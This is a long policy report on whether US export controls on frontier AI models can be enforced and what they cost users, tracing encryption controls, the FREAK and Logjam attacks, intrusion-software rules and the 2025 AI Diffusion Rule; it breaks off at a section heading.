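# Export restrictions on frontier AI models: whether they can be enforced, and what they cost American users

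## What a control on an AI model can reach

An export control forbids sending certain items to certain foreign places or people without a government licence. Governments have long controlled weapons, machine tools and computer chips this way, and have recently begun to control artificial intelligence models. The United States issued its first rule on models in January 2025 and announced four months later that it would rescind the rule. In June 2026 it ordered the American developer Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

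It is unclear whether export restrictions on frontier AI models can work. A government can bind domestic developers and server operators, but this may not keep a capability from foreigners, especially when anyone can already download a comparable model. The restrictions also burden domestic users, who may need the same capability for their work.

### How a capability crosses a border

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, as NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, explains. The developer's computers set these numbers during training, which takes a great many expensive chips, but running the finished model takes far fewer. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers combine) needs nothing more from the developer, because the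 two together make up the entire functioning model, as *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 Harvard Law Review essay, points out.

Some developers keep a model's weights private and sell hosted access. The customer sends prompts to the model on a server through an app or a programming interface (API) and receives replies, but never sees the weights. The provider can refuse a request or close an account. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it, for instance by training it not to refuse requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

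An AI capability can leave a country as a file, when someone downloads, buys or steals a model's weights and then has the whole model. It can also leave as answers. A programmer in Shenzhen can send code to a server in Virginia and get back the flaw in it, but has to send another request to find the next one. Finally, it can leave as training data, when someone collects a large number of answers and trains another model on them. This is called distillation, and it passes on part of the stronger model's ability without its weights.

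These routes can also be combined. A foreign company might distil a closed American model by training its own model on answers from the API, then publish the new model's weights for anyone to copy. Guarding the American model's weights against theft would not prevent this. The provider would have to know who its customers are and notice when one of them is asking questions in order to train a model.

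### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorizes American export controls on civilian goods with military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A control needs an item, a destination or person, a licence requirement and a penalty.

The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for the Act limit an "item" to a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The list omits services, which is why lawyers argue over whether the Act covers hosted access.

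The destination can be a country, but BIS often considers who owns the buyer as well as where it is located. According to *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026), an exporter needs a licence to sell certain advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or one of a group of other restricted countries, even if the buyer is located elsewhere.

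Under the U.S. Code, the Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section allows a fine of up to $1 million for a wilful violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil fine for each violation is up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. If every reply to a foreign user counted as an export, a service that answers millions of prompts a day could commit many violations within hours.

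Five terms from these rules come up again and again in the dispute over models.

A **foreign person** is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee, and any entity not organised under US law. A French engineer on a work visa in Seattle is a foreign person, but her French colleague with a green card is not. The statute also counts anyone inside the country as a "United States person", so the engineer on the visa is both. The law applies to her when she sends things, and it also restricts what others may show her.

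**Deemed export.** BIS's *Export*, the section of the EAR that defines the word, counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague in the same office, their employer has exported the designs to China. In its worked examples, BIS treats an Indian who has become a British citizen as British, so a release to him is an export to the United Kingdom. Deemed exports do not include releases of object code, the form of a program that a machine executes and people can hardly read.

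A deemed export requires a release. Under BIS's *Release*, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or when someone passes it on in speech or writing. A blueprint is released when someone hands it to a foreign visitor, not when the visitor walks past the locked cabinet that holds it. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, giving a foreign employee a copy of a model's weights is probably a release too. The central legal question of the June 2026 order became whether a chatbot's reply is a release.

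BIS can send a company an **is-informed letter**, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a stated transaction, without publishing a rule. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported from Nvidia's securities filings that the government told the company in April 2025 that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. BIS increasingly uses these private letters, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. Under one version of the power, in a section that BIS applies to military intelligence, it can send a letter only if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will serve the military-intelligence bodies of China, Russia or certain other countries. BIS then presumes that it will refuse any licence application. The June order took this form.

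Unclassified technology or software falls outside the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public without restricting its further distribution. eCFR's *Published*, the current text of § 734.7, lists posting on a public website as a form of publication, so a researcher who puts her program on an open web page has taken it out of the rules. The two exceptions are some encryption software and files that a 3D printer or machine tool can use directly to make a gun. BIS can evidently write exceptions, and it could try to write another for model weights.

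### Whom American law binds

What a control can do depends on where the weights are and where they came from.

| Case | Whom US export law binds | What foreigners can do without the consent of anyone it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Closed weights on American servers | The developer and the company that runs the servers, and business customers who pass access on | Steal the weights, use a false identity, or distil the model through its answers |
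| Published weights of American origin | The developer, until publication; after that nobody, so far as the file itself is concerned | Download, run, alter and share the model |
| Published weights of foreign origin | Nobody, so far as the file itself is concerned | Download, run, alter and share the model |

When a model has closed weights and runs on American servers, the government does not need to find users in other countries, because every prompt passes through a company it can fine. But that company may not know who is using the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that businesses build these models into sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents through APIs. An American firm whose internal software passes prompts to a controlled model may be giving its own foreign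 employees access without anyone having chosen to. Thousands of customers, as well as the developer, would then have to sort users by nationality. Anthropic did not attempt this in June 2026 and switched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off for everybody.

Whether BIS can control the export of American weights depends largely on whether they have been published. Before publication, the developer holds a private file that BIS can treat like other technology. After publication, the exclusion for published technology applies, though less clearly if the developer's licence forbids redistribution. The 2025 rule on weights covers only certain advanced closed-weight models, according to its summary in the Federal Register. A future government could narrow the exclusion, which might stop an American company from hosting the file or shipping it abroad, but copies already abroad would still work.

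Published weights from a foreign developer are even further out of reach. The U.S. Code lets the President control items subject to American jurisdiction, whoever handles them, and what US persons do in a few named fields, such as nuclear explosives, missiles, and work for foreign military or intelligence services. An American who helped a foreign spy agency run a Chinese model could well be subject to the control on US persons, but that control would not cover the model itself.

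American law does reach some goods made abroad with American technology. Congress applied this approach in 2024 to certain foreign-made products bound for Iran. Someone might argue that a foreign model trained with controlled American software, or on an American model's answers, belongs in the same class. Even if that argument succeeded, the published exclusion applies regardless of country of origin, and BIS still could not inspect the servers holding the model.

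The government could forbid Americans to use the foreign model, but that would be a restriction on domestic use, not an export control. It would take the model away from Americans without limiting its use in China.

### What the statute requires the government to weigh

Congress foresaw much of this problem. Section 4817 of title 50, part of ECRA, sets up a process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. Paragraph (a)(2)(B), as reproduced by FindLaw, requires them to consider "the development of emerging and foundational technologies in foreign countries", the effect that controls may have "on the development of such technologies in the United States", and how effective the controls are at "limiting the proliferation" of the technologies abroad.

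Foreign development and effectiveness both bear on whether a control can work, because a control does little to limit a technology's spread if foreigners are building the same thing. The domestic factor bears on cost, but its wording is narrow. It concerns the *development* of the technology in the United States, which easily covers a laboratory that loses foreign staff or revenue. It does not clearly cover a hospital that loses the tool it used to look for holes in its own software, because the hospital develops no AI. The Act's opening statement of policy is broader and allows controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy". A fair account of the cost has to include users as well as developers.

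The factors also apply to the process of identifying a technology, which must include a period for public notice and comment, rather than to each licence decision. Once the agencies have identified a technology, the same section lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls by informing a person that a licence is required. Such a letter can take effect at once, and the company that receives it may be unable to tell how far anyone weighed the three factors beforehand. The Commerce Department also cited this provision in its June letter to Anthropic.

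### Foreign availability

Foreign availability is the degree to which buyers shut out by a control can get an equivalent from a source it does not bind. The effect of a unilateral control, which one country applies alone, depends almost entirely on foreign availability, because the control removes only one supplier from the market. If another supplier offers something as good, the buyer switches, and the controlling country loses a sale and gains nothing. If the alternative is worse or arrives later, the country's gain is that difference in quality or time.

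According to a history by the consultancy International Business-Government Counsellors, U.S. officials recognised after the Second World War that controls on militarily useful goods would fail if other countries sold the same goods freely, so they sought common controls with their allies. By 1977 Congress had barred the President from controlling goods that foreigners could get elsewhere in significant quantities and comparable quality, unless he had adequate evidence that lifting the control would harm national security. If he kept the control, he had to start negotiating with the other supplier countries to cut off the foreign supply.

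The present law is less strict. It calls for a process to assess whether a foreign item is comparable in quality and available in sufficient quantities to make the American control ineffective, and a mechanism to address the disparity. Its policy section states that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad "generally are less effective", and would limit them to protecting specific national security and foreign policy interests without ruling them out.

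Published weights change how this test works. Quantity is a real constraint for machine tools, because a foreign factory can build only so many in a year, but a file can be copied without limit. Although chips still limit how many people can run a large model at once, one download can supply a country with the model itself. The test then depends on quality, which varies by task. A foreign model might match an American one at drafting contracts and lag well behind it at finding flaws in software, so a general ranking of models is little help in judging whether a particular control is pointless.

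A defender of unilateral control can grant that foreigners will catch up and still want the delay, if a few months are enough to repair the software that a new model could attack. This seems to be the best argument for controlling a model at all, and testing it requires measuring the length of the lead. The statute sets a longer timetable. Section 4817 has the State Department propose new controls to the international export control bodies. If such a body has not adopted a control within three years, which is several generations of models, the agency in charge may decide whether national security warrants continuing it alone.

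As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are closed and American: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. All three companies have stronger models they have not released. The best open-weight models come from China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all published weights, and they trail the American leaders by some months. American export law therefore directly binds the makers of the best hosted models, but it has no comparable hold on the makers of the best models that anyone can download.

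## 1991 to 2021: controls on encryption and intrusion software

The United States tried to control exports of software long before it tried to control AI models. Until 2000 it restricted encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 2013 it worked with its allies on a control for tools that break into computers. American companies needed both kinds of program to protect themselves, and foreigners could write both.

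### Encryption as a munition

The State Department licenses exports of weapons, and it counted encryption among them. Before 1983 every cryptographic product needed an individual export licence. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports two purposes that senior officials gave for the controls. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, because it stops intelligence agencies from reading the messages they intercept. They also wanted to see what American companies were building, which companies had to describe in detail when they applied for licences. The intelligence officials recognised that interception would decline in the long run.

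Munition status gave the State Department wide discretion over export licenses. It could take as long as it liked over an application and refuse it on general grounds of national interest, even if foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. No court could review its decisions.

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, finished Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and gave it to two friends to put online. Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he had one of them add a "US only" tag to a posting on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. He believed the tag would control where the posting went, but it was only advisory. Volunteers around the world adapted the program to other computers, and by September 1992 they and Zimmermann had released a second version in about ten languages.

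Federal prosecutors began investigating Zimmermann in 1993, according to the Associated Press story *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program* (Weise, 1996). Exporting a munition without a licence was a felony. In January 1996 the US Attorney's office announced that it had dropped the case and declined to give a reason, according to a press release forwarded to a mailing list in *US DoJ Zimmermann Press Release* (McCullagh, 1996). The prosecutor in charge told the Wall Street Journal that people should not conclude that "the Internet is now free for export", as quoted in *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996).

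Twenty years later, Zimmermann's account had shifted a little. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he had wanted the program to spread all over the world, but could not say so during the investigation because it would have helped to prove intent. Nobody could call the copies back, whatever he had intended, and he thinks the investigation made PGP more popular. He also reports a 2004 conversation with Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency that intercepts foreign communications. Morris told him that the NSA had worried most about the published source code, because it would teach many people to write such programs themselves.

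### The 40-bit limit

A 1992 agreement with the software industry let companies export mass-market encryption programs under the Commerce Department's lighter rules, without a munitions licence. The programs had to use one of two approved ciphers with a key of no more than 40 bits, which made the encryption weak.

A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. An attacker with no better method can try them one after another until readable text appears, and each additional bit doubles the work. A machine that tests a billion keys a second can try all 1.1 trillion in about 18 minutes, and on average finds the right one in half that time.

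| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

Computers in the 1990s were much slower than this, but they could already break 40-bit encryption. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, took eight days to decrypt an order form sent to Netscape's online shop, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. It tested about 830,000 keys a second and would have needed 15 days to try every key.

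The National Research Council's committee found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise. The government let banks use encryption of any strength for money transactions. It also generally licensed strong products for the foreign offices of American firms, but only if an American firm controlled the office. One multinational told the committee about a break-in at a customer support site in China, where Chinese nationals apparently copied papers and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but because a Chinese company owned the site, the export rules had hampered the firm's efforts to install encryption there.

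### Whether foreigners went without

Critics of the controls pointed to the number of encryption products on sale abroad. By March 1996, an ongoing survey by the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 products worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council's committee looked at brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and was not impressed. One British product accepted a one-character key. Trusted Information Systems had obtained working copies of fewer than a tenth of the products it listed, so a listing was weak evidence of quality. But the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better.

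The committee concluded that the controls had done much to slow the use of encryption abroad. American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign companies built encryption into ordinary software such as word processors and browsers. People use encryption less when they have to find, download and learn a separate program. Perhaps hundreds of thousands of people had the skill to download one, but most corporate customers wanted a product from an established vendor.

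The committee also recognized that it was hard to credit the controls with this delay, because Americans could use any encryption they liked at home and most of them did not bother either. The major powers built their own systems, some of them practically unbreakable, which controls on American products could not affect. The delay therefore mainly affected ordinary companies and individuals, and governments without the means to build their own systems. Some of these may have been valuable intelligence targets, so the delay could still have been worth having, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies could judge how valuable it was.

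Three years later Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated the old survey at George Washington University. They posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new entries by searching the web. They counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used strong ciphers, such as Triple DES, with keys generally far longer than 40 bits. They judged that foreign products were, on average, as good as American ones.

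This count is useful evidence of supply, but it does not show how many people used the products. A lesser reservation is that Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for the research division of Network Associates, a software company with an interest in looser controls.

The better evidence in Hoffman and colleagues' report is about particular companies. Baltimore Technologies, which had offices in London and Dublin, sold a program that sent the traffic of a 40-bit American browser through its own 128-bit encryption. The German company Brokat offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A presidential advisory subcommittee quoted in the report said that Brokat had half of the European internet banking market by 1998. Encryption made up a tenth or less of Brokat's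 revenue, so the controls also cost American companies sales of other software.

### Bernstein and the retreat of 2000

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he would need one for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and the academic paper that described the method. It withdrew its answer on the paper only after he sued. In 1994 officials also ruled that anyone could export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but that a diskette with the same programs on it was a defence article.

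While the case was in the courts, Clinton's executive order of November 1996, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), set the terms for moving commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. In a memorandum in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), he cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the market to the American economy. Commerce's rules normally required officials to consider foreign availability, but Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement. He determined that exports could do harm even where comparable products were available abroad, and that the facts about foreign supply were too sensitive for a court to examine. He also directed officials to control encryption software for what it does, regardless of any information it might convey to a reader. The text of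 the order does not support the account in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), which describes the move as an admission that nobody could contain published mathematics.

For two years, the Commerce Department used its new authority to let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they committed to developing "key recovery". This would allow someone other than the user to obtain the key, including the government when legally authorized.

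Bernstein continued his case against the new regulator and won in the Ninth Circuit. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three judges held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on publishing it. The rules let officials refuse a license whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, set no deadline once an application reached the President, and allowed no appeal to a court. The judges expressed no opinion on object code, which, like model weights, people cannot read.

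According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor so that more judges could rehear the case, then sent the case back to the lower court in April 2000 because the government had changed the rules.

*Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), issued by the Bureau of Export Administration, which later became BIS, let companies sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers, usually after a technical review, except in seven countries that the United States classed as supporters of terrorism. Companies could also sell retail encryption products to foreign governments. American companies could share encryption technology with their foreign employees in the United States without a review. Anyone could post free encryption source code online after emailing the agency its location.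 Posting the code would not by itself count as knowingly making a forbidden export, even though people in a forbidden country could download it.

Zimmermann calls this a collapse, which is a fair description of the effort to delay the spread of encryption. But the government kept much of its other purpose, since it still reviewed many products before sale and required licences to sell more specialised ones to foreign governments. The reason officials gave way when they did is less clear. They announced the new policy in September 1999, four months after Bernstein's victory and three months after Hoffman and colleagues had presented their survey to Congress. CSPRI's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a later university note on the project, says only that the survey "arguably" led to changes.

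### Weak encryption at home

No American law limited encryption inside the United States, but many Americans got the weaker export version. Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops and offered a free one for download. Because foreigners could download the free version, Netscape kept that version's encryption weak enough to export. Most of Netscape's American users chose it because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could install a stronger one, but the National Research Council's committee expected many would not.

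Neither company had to do this. But American software and hardware companies made about half their sales abroad, and a second version was cheap to write but much more expensive to market and support. The controls also affected products whose main purpose was not secrecy. Kerberos, a free system for checking the identity of users on a network, included a small amount of encryption code. Most sites that distributed it removed that code, which also removed the part that made the identity checks work.

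The weak modes outlived the rules by 15 years because websites and browsers kept the old export code to work with old software. In March 2015, researchers at INRIA, Microsoft Research and the Spanish institute IMDEA showed that this was dangerous, with an attack called FREAK. Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains why engineers had thought the code harmless. They wrongly assumed that two modern programs would choose strong encryption, that almost no servers still offered the weak kind, and that breaking a weak key for every connection would be too much trouble.

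FREAK targets the step in which a browser and a website agree on how to encrypt their traffic. With the RSA method, the site sends the browser a large number that is the product of two primes that it keeps private. The browser uses this number to encrypt a secret from which both sides derive their key, so anyone who can factor the number can read the secret. Export versions used numbers of at most 512 bits, which are much easier to factor than the longer numbers normally used.

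1. An attacker on the network between the two changes the browser's request for ordinary RSA into a request for export RSA.
2. A site that still supports the old mode replies with a 512-bit number and vouches for it with its own certificate.
3. The browser should reject a weak number that it never asked for. Flawed software accepted it, as the CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) warned.
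4. The attacker factors the number, which took some seven hours according to the Linux news site LWN. Many servers reused one weak number for long periods, so an attacker who had factored it could impersonate the site on later connections.

The flaw affected software used by Safari, Internet Explorer and the Android browser. The discoverers' report, prosecco-inria's *FREAK* (2015), includes the NSA's public website among the sites that still supported export RSA.

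Logjam followed two months later. It attacked Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key, in which both sides do arithmetic with a shared prime number. The export version used a 512-bit prime, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same one. After a week of computing on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute. *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) points out that a browser could not tell an export exchange from an ordinary one, so the fault lay in the protocol itself. Nadia Heninger's *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* puts the share of popular sites open to attack at 10% for FREAK, 8% for Logjam, and 25% for a third attack, DROWN, in March 2016. These figures measure only exposed sites, and how many people lost anything is unknown. Engineers had built the weak modes to comply with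 a rule about foreigners, and Americans were still exposed long after the rule had gone.

### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries (41 in 2013) that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods to control. Each country enforces the lists through its own law. In December 2013, after reports that governments were using commercial spyware against dissidents, the members added an entry on "intrusion software". They defined it as software that evades a computer's monitoring tools or defeats its defences, and either extracts data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

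The members controlled products that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected laptop would not be exporting a controlled item. In May 2015, BIS proposed an American version of the controls that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada.

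Security researchers objected that this described their work. Penetration testers break into clients' networks, with permission, to find holes before criminals do, and they need products that generate and deliver attacks. A researcher in Texas who finds a flaw in a German company's router will often write a working attack to prove the flaw is real. Sending the details to the manufacturer could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software, and explaining the attack to an Indian colleague at the next desk could be a deemed export. Defenders dealing with a break-in cannot wait weeks for a licence, as a spyware company can.

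Commerce dropped the proposal after these objections, and the American government returned to its Wassenaar partners to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members narrowed the software entry to products for commanding and controlling intrusion software, and exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. BIS issued its new rule in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original entry. The rule lets companies export most cybersecurity products without a licence. It still requires one for many sales to governments that the United States regards as a security risk, and for exports that the seller knows or has reason to know will be used to break into systems without their owners' permission.

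Cody cites the episode as evidence that no law can draw "a distinction the technology itself doesn't make" between attack and defence. The 2015 proposal supports his claim, but the 2021 rule bases the distinction on who the customer is and what the seller knows about the intended use. A company that sells an expensive product to a few hundred customers can follow such a rule. It is much harder to follow for a company with millions of users, who can lie about who they are and whose requests to find a flaw in code look the same whether they mean to repair it or exploit it.

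### How far an AI model resembles these programs

Encryption software was cheap to write. The source code of Snuffle took up fewer than four printed pages, and Zimmermann wrote the first PGP largely at his own expense, missing five mortgage payments. Anyone with a textbook and enough skill could do something similar in another country. A frontier model costs far more to produce, and the chips it needs, unlike code, are physical goods that customs officers can stop. Few organisations can build a rival, so export controls on a model may delay competitors for longer than they would if knowing the method were enough. If one of those few publishes its weights, though, others can copy the model without paying to train one. The National Research Council's committee made a similar point about encryption in 1996, observing that a single copy taken abroad could be the seed for any number of others.

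A closed model also differs from PGP in where it runs. An encryption program has to run on the user's own machine, so selling it abroad meant giving the buyer a copy. A closed model runs on the provider's servers, so users never receive a copy and the provider can refuse their next request. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a control on models to work better than the controls on encryption did. Hosting does not solve the problem Netscape had with its free download, when it could not reliably tell Americans from foreigners and gave everybody the weak version. Anthropic had a similar problem in June 2026 and gave nobody access to the controlled models.

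Convenience may matter as much as either of these differences. Strong encryption was free to download throughout the 1990s, but most people used whatever came with their browser, so a control on the most convenient product had some effect. A foreign office worker who loses an American model may likewise put up with a worse one for a time. But a government that wants to break into other countries' networks has a strong reason to find or build a substitute, as the major powers did with their codes.

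## 2009 to 2025: hosted software and the first rule on model weights

By the late 2000s companies were renting out computing power and software over the internet, and some asked BIS whether a foreigner who used an American server was receiving an export. BIS answered each company with an advisory opinion, a letter that applies the existing rules to the facts in that company's question, and published the letters with the names removed. BIS can take a different view in a later regulation.

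### The cloud opinions

BIS issued the first of these opinions in January 2009, in answer to a company that rented out computing capacity. BIS said the EAR did not cover this service, because the provider sent the customer no commodity, software or technology. If the provider also gave customers a program for connecting to the service, the ordinary rules would apply to that program. BIS also said that a customer who used the service to produce controlled data and sent the data abroad was the exporter of that data.

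Cloud companies employ foreign engineers to maintain their servers, and these engineers may see customers' files, including controlled designs. In 2011, BIS told a provider that it did not need deemed-export licences for such staff. BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data, so it made no deemed export when a foreign administrator screened that data.

In November 2014, BIS answered a company's question about letting customers abroad use controlled software on its servers over the internet. BIS said the company would not be exporting the software as long as the software stayed on the server and the customers did not download it.

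On this reasoning, a customer in Lagos who types questions into a chatbot in Virginia uses the model's weights but receives no export of them. The opinions give less guidance on the chatbot's replies. In the 2009 case, the provider supplied computing power for the customer's own data, whereas a chatbot's provider also supplies the answer, which may contain technical information that the customer did not have. None of the three companies had asked about such answers, and lawyers were still arguing over them when the government applied the rules to Fable 5 in June 2026. Members of Congress have proposed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would cover remote use directly.

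### The 2016 definition of a release

In June 2016 BIS rewrote several definitions in the EAR, including "release". The older text treated a foreign national's visual inspection of American equipment as a release of technology. The new text counts an inspection only if it reveals technology, and BIS explained that being able to access the technology is not enough. But anyone who hands over a password or decryption key, knowing that doing so would release controlled technology, needs the same licence as for handing over the technology itself.

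The 2016 rule also let companies keep encrypted technology on foreign servers without a licence. The technology must be unclassified and stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, and the company must not deliberately store it in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo. A developer could use this provision to keep a backup of its weights in Ireland, but it is little help for running the model there, because the server has to decrypt the weights to compute with them.

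The requirement that something be revealed favours hosted models, because a user can ask a model a million questions without seeing any of its weights, even if the answers are enough to distil it.

### What counts as published

To count as published under § 734.7, software or technology must be available to the public without limits on passing it on. The section lists public websites, subscriptions that anyone can buy, public libraries, and conferences open to the interested public as ways to publish. It also covers sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, reviewers or conference organisers with the intention of making it public.

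A developer can therefore charge for a published item but cannot choose who gets it. Weights on an open download page count as published if the licence lets anyone pass on copies, but weights sent only to approved researchers who promise not to share them do not. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from 2024, lets users redistribute the model but requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission to use it. This condition mostly limits use rather than redistribution, so Llama 3.1 probably counts as published.

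The developer does not need government approval to publish and, except for some encryption software, does not have to notify anyone. The exclusion applies only to what the developer has made public, so an American engineer who privately teaches a foreign company unpublished methods for retraining an open model may still be exporting technology.

### The power over emerging technologies

From 2001 to 2018 the EAR rested mostly on the President's emergency powers, because the earlier export statute had lapsed. ECRA gave the rules a permanent basis and, in section 4817, added the process for identifying emerging and foundational technologies. The Commerce Department must control any technology the agencies identify and, at a minimum, require a licence for exports to countries under an American embargo, including an arms embargo like the one on China.

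In November 2018 BIS asked for public comments on 14 broad fields that might contain such technologies. One was artificial intelligence and machine learning, including neural networks and speech recognition. BIS did not follow with a general control on AI, but in January 2020 it began requiring a licence to export one narrow kind of software to any country except Canada. The software trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images and similar data. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of chips used to train models. Until 2025 no entry on the control list covered the weights of a general-purpose model.

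### Classification 4E091

The first such entry came in the last week of the Biden administration. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. Most of it concerned chips. To explain the controls on weights, BIS cited intelligence assessments that advanced models could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and enable mass surveillance. BIS also expected benefits in healthcare and education if trustworthy organisations held the models under secure conditions. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the BIS announcement that the government wanted to spread American AI abroad while keeping the facilities that train frontier models in the United States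 and closely allied countries.

BIS numbered the new entry on the control list 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology; software would have had a D. The deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code, so classifying model weights as technology meant BIS had to write an exemption for employees.

According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. China's draft controls of late 2026 use the same threshold.

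Developers can estimate a model's training operations by multiplying its number of weights by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. Llama 3.1's largest version has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. A developer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 145 days to reach the threshold.

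### Who needed a licence

BIS required a licence to send 4E091 weights to any country, but exempted many recipients. The rule's text, reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, a public collection of AI laws, lists 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company could receive the weights without a licence if it and any parent company had their headquarters in the United States or one of these places. It also had to store the weights in a secure facility outside Macau and the countries under an arms embargo.

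BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to everyone else, including companies from China but also from India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, a NATO ally. An American cloud company could run a controlled model in a secure data centre in India, but could not give the weights to an Indian company without such a licence. Indian companies could get licences for advanced chips much more easily, up to a national quota, so BIS was stricter about model weights than about the chips that could be used to train models.

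Permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the partner countries could work with controlled weights whatever their nationality. A Chinese engineer on the permanent staff of an American laboratory therefore needed no licence.

BIS also tried to control weights made abroad. If a foreign company trained a model above the threshold in a data centre equipped with controlled American chips, the weights came under American rules wherever they went next. BIS also warned companies that rented out computing power that helping a customer from outside the listed countries to train a 4E091 model created a substantial risk of an illegal export. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* describes this as an attempt to close a loophole, since the chip rules did not clearly cover renting the chips to Chinese developers. The attempt relied on treating the new model, rather than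 the rented computer, as the export.

BIS did not restrict the use of hosted models. Its conditions for approved data centres abroad expressly allowed customers to use models through an API, and this would change only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. The conditions focused on preventing theft of model weights. Operators had to keep the weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to those machines. If the permitted rate would let someone copy out the weights in six months or less, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a one-terabyte model, that threshold is about 63 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home internet connection.

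### A threshold that moved with open models

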